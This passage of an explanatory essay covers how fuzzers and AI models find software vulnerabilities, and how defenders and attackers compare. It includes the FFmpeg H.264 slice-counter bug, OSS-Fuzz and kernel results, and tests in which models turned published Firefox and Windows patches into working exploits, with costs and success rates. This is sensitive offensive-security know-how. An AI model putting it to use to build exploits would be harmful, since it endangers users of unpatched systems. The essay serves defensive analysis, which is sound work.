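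A fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, surrounds each object with forbidden memory and checks every access. It also delays the reuse of freed memory, which helps it catch use-after-free bugs. Its alarms are very reliable. Carlini and colleagues credit such tools for the fact that all 112 bugs Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers, after tests of Opus 4.6, were real. AddressSanitizer can still miss bugs, because it doesn't flag a stray write that jumps over the forbidden memory and lands inside another live object.

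### Running a line is not testing every state

Suppose a program splits a restaurant bill by dividing the total by the number of people. A test with four people covers that line, but the line fails only when the number is zero. If the program stores the number in 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible values, and the coverage report is the same whether the fuzzer has tried one or all of them.

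Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. The bug was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's statement that automated testing tools had hit the bug "five million times" without catching it.

H.264 divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each part of the frame belongs to, using numbers from 0 to 65,535. The decoder first fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice". But it doesn't limit the slice counter, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is also numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position next to that slice for part of it and writes out of bounds in memory.

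Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so the faulty code runs constantly without doing harm. Coverage does little to help a fuzzer reach the dangerous number of slices. AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers, counts how often a branch runs, but it puts every count of 128 or more in the same category. It therefore treats a frame with 60,000 slices as no more promising than one with 200. Fuzzers also favour small files because they are faster to process, but a frame with that many slices needs a large file.

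Five million runs is not many for a fuzzer, which can process 25 times as many inputs in a day on a small library. But even billions of random changes would be unlikely to produce 65,536 valid slices in one frame, whereas someone who reads the code can work out the required number. The bug was probably of little use to an attacker (see the section on memory errors), so it is better evidence of a gap in fuzzing than of a serious danger.

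Anthropic also tested its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity levels, and in ten fully patched targets it took complete control of what the program ran next. Opus 4.6 took control of none. Some of the crashes may have had the same cause, so there may be fewer than 595 distinct bugs. The ten takeovers are stronger evidence that long-running fuzzing had missed serious bugs.

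### Estimating what is left

Fuzzing can go on forever, so developers have to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, counts as a species. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and has seen f₁ behaviours exactly once, the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is about

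f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. To see why it works, we can pick one of the n inputs at random and imagine that it came last. Its behaviour would have been new only if no other input had shown it, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The table shows the first day.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input shows a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
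|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million | 98% |

The expected time for AFL to find a new path rose from about a minute and a half after 12 hours of fuzzing to about 15 minutes after 24 hours. Six more days raised the estimated share of paths found by less than two percentage points. None of the 973 million inputs crashed the library.

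The last column of the table comes from a related formula. If f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice, the number not yet seen is roughly

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, f₂ was 70, so the formula gives 447² / 140, or about 1,430 unseen paths beyond the 4,944 already found. After 24 hours, f₂ was 42 and the estimate fell to about 107. This was too low, because AFL found around 300 more paths by the end of the week.

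One reason for such errors is that a coverage-guided fuzzer changes how it samples as it runs. Adding a single file to its collection can let it reach a whole new region of the program. AFL's coverage of libjpeg-turbo's code jumped from 70.5% to 83.3% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while a forecast based on the first ten minutes gave 71.7%. Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as the fuzzer ran more inputs.

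The estimate also applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its seeds. It gives the chance that a random input will trigger new behaviour, but an attacker who understands the code can build a rare input on purpose. If that chance is one in a million, there is good reason to stop the fuzzing run, though the program may still be unsafe.

### Why new bugs become so expensive

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines, using more than four years of processor time to fuzz nearly 300 programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. In their data, 512 machines would reduce the average time to find a set of known vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to less than one minute. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional bug multiplies the number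 needed. If each new bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten new bugs require 1,024 times as many.

This happens because some bugs are much less likely to appear than others. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts from the section on race conditions to four bugs, each a tenth as likely to appear as the one before.

| Inputs | Bug A: 1 in a million | Bug B: 1 in 10 million | Bug C: 1 in 100 million | Bug D: 1 in a billion | Average number found |
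|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 3.6 |

Each row has ten times as many inputs as the row above but yields only about one more bug. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical ones in a month with 2.5 million. By their rule, finding another five in a month would take about 250 million machines.

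Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary fuzzing runs, as if the machines could share every discovery instantly. Real machines would lose some time coordinating, so they would take longer than this estimate. The researchers also removed the seeds that came with the OSS-Fuzz projects, because many fuzzers given those seeds stopped making progress almost immediately. This gave them a curve to measure, but it describes fuzzers that start from nothing rather than ones that have already run for years.

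The rule fit some programs less well than others. In separate AFL tests on six programs, returns fell even faster for three of them. With libxml2, a library that reads structured text, coverage growth unexpectedly sped up, so the researchers let some runs continue for three months and found two periods of steady growth. A flat stretch may therefore mean that the fuzzer has not yet reached the next part of the program.

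*Raise or Check?* (2026) gives more recent figures on how much fuzzing it takes to find a vulnerability. It simulates ways of deciding when a project in continuous fuzzing should get extra sessions. One simple strategy used 35,925 sessions to find 209 vulnerabilities, or about 172 sessions each. The most efficient strategy needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability and the least efficient about 680. The choice of what to fuzz therefore matters a great deal, but these averages don't show how quickly the number of sessions needed per vulnerability rises.

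### What fuzzing found in the Linux kernel

Syzbot has reported tens of thousands of Linux kernel bugs, but they are mostly different from the ones people exploit in Google's kernelCTF contest. Only three of the 100 contest bugs in *Patch-to-PoC*'s set were bugs Syzbot could discover.

The researchers explain that many contest bugs involve complex races, which give a fuzzer almost no coverage signal. But only 24 of the 100 were races, so the fuzzer must have missed at least 73 of the bugs outside the overlap for some other reason. Some may need a long sequence of requests that leaves the kernel in an unusual state.

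The kernelCTF contest also selects for bugs that fuzzing missed. When Syzbot finds a bug, it publishes a report, and kernel developers often fix the bug before anyone can enter it in the contest. Fuzzing could therefore have removed hundreds of exploitable bugs that never reached kernelCTF, so the small overlap does not show that fuzzing finds only 3% of exploitable bugs.

*Patch-to-PoC* also compares its agent with SyzDirect, a directed fuzzer for the Linux kernel. A directed fuzzer aims for a chosen piece of code, such as the lines a patch changed, and favours inputs that get closer to it. This makes it better suited than an ordinary fuzzer to reproducing a known bug. The comparison used Syzbot bugs from SyzDirect's evaluation.

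| | Agent with GPT-5.1 Codex Max | SyzDirect |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced | 57 of 85 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Average time for a success | 17 minutes | 11.7 hours |
| Average time including failures | 22 minutes | 18.9 hours |

The samples differ because the researchers could not rebuild the kernels for 15 of the original 100 bugs. They took SyzDirect's results from its paper instead of rerunning it. The missing bugs cannot reverse the ranking, because the agent would still lead 57 to 42 if all 42 of SyzDirect's successes were among the remaining 85 bugs. SyzDirect also had ten runs at each bug and needed only one to succeed.

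A more serious problem for the comparison is that the model might have been trained on some of the answers. Syzbot publishes programs that trigger many of its bugs, and the SyzDirect paper came out in 2023, before the model's training cutoff. The times also come from different computers. These problems could reduce the agent's lead, but they are unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference in speed. The agent cost an average of $2.19 per bug.

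The agent reproduced 56% of the kernelCTF bugs in its first round and did better on the Syzbot bugs. This suggests that bugs a fuzzer can find are somewhat easier for a model too.

### How models extend fuzzing

Running a fuzzer on more machines tests more inputs but does not change the odds that each input triggers a particular bug. A language model can improve those odds by writing better seeds, better harnesses and new checks. In the "SCAN" example, the model can read the comparison and write a file that passes it. The fuzzer can then make thousands of changes to the rest of the file every second.

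*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that worked this way in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The system used static analysis to list the functions that each harness could reach and the chains of calls leading to them. Language models used this information to write inputs that might trigger a bug. If an input didn't cause a crash, the system added it to the seed folder of an ordinary fuzzer, libFuzzer. Such inputs were often close to working, so a few random changes could sometimes trigger the bug. The system deleted each file after ten minutes to keep the folder from growing too large.

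The contest's final round had 60 challenges, all based on real open-source programs in C or Java. Some contained bugs that the organisers had planted. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to produce an input that triggered a sanitizer when run through one of the provided harnesses. A valid proof earned up to two points and a valid patch up to six, with fewer points for later submissions. A patch had to block every team's proofs of the bug and let the program still pass its normal tests.

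Sheng's team placed fourth among the seven finalists. Its system found 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days, and patched 14 of them, using about 100 virtual machines. Because the models and the fuzzer ran together, the total does not show how many bugs either would have found alone. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that the finalists together found 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software.

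These results, from August 2025, show that automated systems could find and repair real bugs without human help during the contest. But the organisers had supplied two of the hardest parts, a harness and a reliable way to recognise success. The final also had no challenges involving the Linux kernel, the most difficult target. Only one team solved the kernel challenge in the semi-final, according to *Patch-to-PoC*.

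Models have since taken over more of the preparation. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a September review of research on Linux kernel bugs, describes two examples. KernelGPT writes the descriptions of kernel requests that syzkaller needs, a job that previously required experts. KNighter writes static analysis checkers, each of which can search the whole kernel for a particular kind of mistake. Developers can reuse these descriptions and checkers without paying to run the model again.

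A model can also decide where to focus a fuzzer, as Opus 4.6 did in the search that found the race in the Linux bonding driver. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports around 200 unique crashes in the Linux kernel, found with AI-assisted methods. By October 2026, more than 20 of the bugs had catalogue numbers and the others were still being disclosed.

People had been running syzkaller on the kernel since 2016, so 200 new crashes suggest that the model's guidance helped. But the researchers did not report how many crashes the same fuzzer would have found in the same time without the model. There may also be fewer bugs than crashes. Bai and colleagues note that one kernel bug can produce many different crash reports, which automatic tools do not always group correctly.

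### Do models help only when an oracle can check them?

Bai and colleagues conclude that language models are closing the gap between finding a kernel bug and delivering a fix "only where coupled to a grounded oracle". This conclusion covers the whole process of dealing with a bug, not just discovery.

Their own repair experiment gives it some support. They tested 13 ways of using models to write patches for 80 difficult kernel crashes. The best method fixed five, and another fixed none even though it was given the names of the files that needed changing. A crash can show that a bug exists, but no comparable test shows that a patch follows all the kernel's unwritten rules about locks and object lifetimes.

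However, most of these methods could not compile their patches and run them against the original crash, though some were designed to. This restriction may partly explain the low scores. To measure the value of an oracle, researchers would need to test the same model on the same bugs with and without one.

A model can notice a bug without an oracle, meaning an automatic check that the bug is real. OpenAI's o3 found the ksmbd logout bug just by reading the code, though Heelan had to pick it out from many false reports. An expert can sort through such reports for one part of the kernel, but not for thousands of projects, so large searches depend on an automatic check.

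Agents also need more than a reliable check. The agent in *Patch-to-PoC* had a sanitizer to confirm every success, yet it often failed because it misunderstood the bug. Races add another difficulty because a crash that happens once may be impossible to repeat on demand. Among the fixed Syzbot bugs that Bai and colleagues studied, 45% of concurrency bugs had no program that reproduced them, compared with 22% of the others. When a crash can't be repeated, an agent may first have to build its own oracle, as one did for the race in the bonding driver.

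## Whether attackers and defenders find the same bugs

Fixing a bug stops an attacker only if the attacker would otherwise have used that bug. Two 2017 studies estimated that between about 6% and 20% of vulnerabilities were independently found by someone else within a year. AI models have probably raised that rate, because many people now search the same code with the same few models. But a fix also shows attackers where the bug was, and a model can sometimes turn that information into an exploit within hours.

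### Measuring the overlap

Overlap is the share of an attacker's bugs that defenders also find. If a is the attacker's chance of finding a particular bug and d is the defenders' chance, the expected overlap is roughly

Σ(a·d) / Σa

where Σ means adding up the values for every bug in the program. The formula assumes that the two sides work separately, so one side's luck with a bug does not affect the other's.

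Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones.

| Bugs | Attacker's chance | Defenders' chance | Attacker finds | Both find | Only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 hard | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | | | 100 | 81.5 | 18.5 |

The defenders find 81.5% of the bugs the attacker finds, almost entirely because both find the easy ones. If the developers first use fuzzing to find and fix all the easy bugs, the attacker finds 10 of the remaining bugs and the defenders find an average of 0.5 of those 10, so the overlap falls to 5%.

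The developers are still better off than before, because the number of bugs only the attacker finds has dropped from 18.5 to 9.5. A low overlap can therefore mean a program is well tested.

The effect of a better model is less obvious if attackers and defenders both get it. In the next table, both sides have the same chance of finding each of the 100 hard bugs.

| Each side's chance | Overlap | Only the attacker finds |
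|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1 |

As models find more of the hard bugs, the overlap between what attackers and defenders find rises steadily, but the number of bugs found only by attackers rises at first and then falls. A program can therefore be in more danger when both sides have a model that finds half the hard bugs than when both have one that finds a tenth. Defenders benefit if they get the model first, or once it finds nearly all the bugs.

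Some evidence suggests that models improve defenders' chances of finding hard bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that sandbox escapes are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing, and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

### Estimating how many bugs are left

Researchers can estimate how many bugs a large program contains by comparing the results of two separate searches. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

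With bugs, suppose that one team finds n₁, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists. If the second team was equally likely to find any bug, the first team's share of its list (m / n₂) should be close to the first team's share of all N bugs (n₁ / N). This gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the teams find 60 and 50 bugs and have 30 in common, the program has about 100.

The estimate is too low when both teams find the same bugs easy. In the first example, the attacker finds 100 bugs, the defenders find 95 and both find 81.5, so the formula gives about 117 bugs instead of the true 200. Shared tools make this worse. If two teams run the same model and find the same 50 bugs, the formula gives a total of 50, however many bugs remain. The estimate is too high when the teams search different parts of the code, because they find few of the same bugs even if together they have found most of them.

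A small real example comes from dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. Its maintainer, Simon Kelley, announced six serious flaws in May 2026. *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the announcement and lists who reported each flaw. One person reported five of them. Four others together reported three, including two of those five. The formula gives a total of 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5 serious flaws, so one or two should have remained unfound.

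Kelley expected many more reports. He had fixed many other security bugs in the preceding weeks, and wrote that the "tsunami of AI-generated bug reports shows no signs of stopping". The six were only the flaws he considered serious enough to warn vendors about in advance, so the estimate is weak evidence about the rest of the program. The reporters may also have used similar tools.

### How often two parties find the same bug

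The two 2017 studies measured collisions in different ways. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. The vulnerabilities stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

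*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year.

RAND's figure is closer to the overlap in the formula, because it measures how many of one side's secret bugs the public found. The other study compares people who all reported bugs to the same developers, often using similar methods and seeking the same rewards. Stockpile owners may also prefer bugs that others are unlikely to notice.

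Collisions now seem more common. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, said that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates and blamed AI. That is a share of reports, so it can't be compared directly with the 2017 figures. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, there are 70 different bugs, and anywhere from 1 to 30 of them (1% to 43%) could have had more than one finder.

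Several of the six dnsmasq flaws had more than one finder. In CERT/CC's official notice, Cullen and Jaconski credit four people with one flaw and two with another. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRYCJNAP · dnsmasq* records that an unreleased Anthropic model found a third flaw on the list. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's Codex flagged patterns that matched four of the six before they received catalogue numbers. The Hacker News (2026) names those four. Together, these records show that five of the six flaws were each found by at least two parties, or three of the six without OpenAI's matches, which may not all have been confirmed findings.

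All these finders were on the defenders' side. Kelley inferred from the number of duplicates that attackers must have found the same bugs, and concluded that long embargoes, which keep a flaw secret while people prepare fixes, "seem kind of pointless". That inference is reasonable for bugs that four people found separately, but it doesn't apply to bugs that nobody has reported.

In May 2026, OpenAI's safety testers used GPT-5.5 to find a vulnerability in Firefox's WebAssembly code, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says this led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If all five relied on that bug, the collision rate would be 83%.

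However, the same update fixed several other flaws. Mozilla (2026) credits at least four of them to a researcher known as ggwhyp, whose contest entry the organisers had rejected. Dustin Childs, one of the organisers, said that the fix for ggwhyp's bug had eliminated other Firefox entries, according to Security Point Break (2026). The withdrawals may therefore involve more than one bug. An update can also break an exploit without fixing the bug it uses. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the organisers' record of the first day, lists one of the withdrawals without giving a reason. Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported the next day that the one Firefox team that did compete could not get its exploit working in time.

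The Linux kernel gives a larger sample. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the bugs from OpenAI's October run, which would be about 316 of the 948. An attacker could have learned of those bugs by reading the discussions. The figure does not show how many people in the discussions had realised that a bug could give someone full control of a machine, or how many of the other two thirds attackers already knew about.

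Firefox also shows that one search can miss many bugs that a later one finds. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Firefox 150 then included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. SecurityWeek notes that the official list for that release credits Claude with only three catalogue entries, so many of the 271 were probably minor. Even so, a developer who had searched only with Opus 4.6 would have missed many of the bugs that an attacker with Mythos Preview could find.

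### From a published fix to an exploit

Overlap protects nobody until people install the fix. If f is the chance that a fix arrives before an attack, defenders block only about

f × Σ(a·d) / Σa

of the attacker's bugs. With an overlap of 81.5%, and half the fixes arriving in time, that is about 41%.

A fix goes through several stages before it reaches users. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, lists them for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Someone has to check the report, write a patch and test it. Another company, such as a mobile carrier, may have to approve the update. Users then have to install it and sometimes restart their machines for it to take effect.

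Once a fix is published, an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed. This used to take experts a long time. WannaCry, an attack that spread around the world in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do it.

The Firefox test used 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine. For each patch, every model received the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and three attempts each at triggering the bug. If any model succeeded, every model had three more attempts at turning the resulting crash into an exploit. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach.

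The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. For each of 21 fixes, the models had the compiled kernel from before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public description of the bug. They had to start from an ordinary account and gain full control of the machine.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
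| Firefox bugs triggered | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox bugs exploited | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows bugs triggered | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows bugs exploited for full control | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit and about 12 hours to produce all eight. The typical fix in this test had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released a Firefox version containing it. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

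Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one rated "unlikely" to gain full control. A company that delays updates based on these ratings may therefore be exposed to attack. Even Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's computers, and does not force a restart until day 11.

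The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox. The times are for the fastest successful attempt at each bug, so someone running one attempt after another would take longer. Neither point applies to the main Windows result, where the exploits gave full control and the cost was low.

The study also shows why people with the same model are likely to find the same bugs. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each Firefox patch, and it triggered seven of the bugs on every attempt. Any defender or attacker who ran it on the patches for those bugs would almost certainly have succeeded, while results on the other bugs depended more on luck.

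In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to attack the complete Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Firefox had already moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), but the remaining gap between publishing a fix and releasing it was long enough for the model to build an exploit. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

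The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including setup and preliminary tests, so $1,000 is the cost of repeating a method that already works. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

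Some attackers may not even need the finished fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a library for web servers written in the programming language OCaml, reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that he saw requests testing for a particular bug minutes after he publicly proposed a fix for it. His own agents could also find the bug from a rough idea of what it was. This is one person's experience with a small library, but it suggests that keeping a bug's details secret gives less protection than it used to.

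### Maintainers can review only so many reports

A maintainer first has to decide whether a report is correct. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a rise in discovered vulnerabilities from around 500 for version 6.9 of the kernel to nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. Unlike the kernel, most projects have few developers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that found that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten people wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

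Even a correct report can take a lot of work to handle. Michał Górny, a developer of the Gentoo version of Linux, gives the example of bugs that only slow a program down. Whether they are vulnerabilities depends on how people use the program. In *The next circle of security hell* (2026), he adds that maintainers also have to check whether a proposed fix works and whether it breaks something else.

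Suppose a small project receives 20 reports a week and can deal with 15. The backlog grows by five a week, or 260 a year, and better bug-finding makes it grow faster. If 30% of the reports are duplicates and someone removes them first, 14 remain and the project can keep up. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding and remove duplicates and false reports before anything reaches a maintainer.

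Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers and defenders now have the same bottleneck, because anyone can ask a model for possible bugs but somebody still has to work out which ones are real. The burden is slightly lighter for attackers, who can skip any report that looks difficult and pursue the most promising one, while a maintainer who skips a difficult report may leave a serious bug in place.

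### Who gains in the long run

Mozilla is the most optimistic of the organisations involved. Its post *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered* says that Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that humans can. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model found, and that he did not expect future models to uncover kinds of bugs that people cannot understand. If he is right, the number of bugs is limited, and developers can leave attackers with fewer by fixing them.

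Defenders can also search a program repeatedly and fix the bugs they find for all users. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a hard bug, 45 independent searches have a 90% chance of finding it. But repeated searches with the same model are not fully independent. In *Patch-to-PoC*, further attempts soon stopped producing new successes, so using several different models may work better.

Developers of closed-source software have the source code, while attackers have to work from the compiled program. Working without the source still slows a model down, but eight full Windows exploits for about $2,000 each suggest that it is not a strong barrier. Developers of open-source software do not have this advantage, because attackers can read the source too.

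OpenAI puts more weight on giving trusted defenders its most capable models and helping them install fixes. A head start can be very valuable because it lets defenders find hard bugs while attackers' chances are still low, but it may not last long. In mid-May, about a month after Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities, Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was generally available, though its normal safety filters block much exploit work. GLM 5.3 followed in August, and Epoch AI's researchers triggered no safeguards when they used it against Firefox.

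The traditional argument for attackers is that they need only one bug, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Schneier made this argument in his book *Secrets and Lies* in 2000. The numbers from the first example show how strong it is. The attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard bugs. If defenders find each one with a chance of 90%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that they missed:

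1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Defenders have to raise their own chance to 99% to bring this below 10%. The argument is weaker for a browser with a sandbox, where the attacker usually needs several bugs that work together.

Slow patching is the attackers' other main advantage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in May 2026 that AI-driven exploitation may "significantly outpace vendors' capacity to publish corrective measures", according to The Hacker News. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that monthly updates and gradual releases no longer work. They recommend faster updates, but consider preventing bugs a more durable solution, for example by using memory-safe languages.

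New code also brings new bugs, and so do some fixes. Górny suspects that people who rush to patch everything may be making matters worse. Suppose that developers add b bugs a year and remove a fraction r of the existing stock each year. The stock stops changing when the two are equal, at

b / r

With 200 new bugs a year and 20% of the stock removed annually, the stock of bugs settles at 1,000. If better models raise the share removed to 80%, it settles at 250. If AI-written code then doubles the number of new bugs, it settles at 500. The stock never reaches zero while developers keep adding bugs, but it can become much smaller than it is today.

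That depends largely on catching bugs before they reach users. OpenAI reports that three of the five exploitable bugs it found in Chrome's V8 engine were caught and fixed within days of being introduced. A project that checks every change this way could keep b low, and defenders would see each new bug at least as early as an attacker.

I think this could plausibly give defenders a lasting advantage in browsers and other software that updates itself every week. That advantage is much less likely in industrial control systems and medical devices, which may wait months for a maintenance window or never receive an update. Every bug that defenders find and publish can give attackers another way into these systems.
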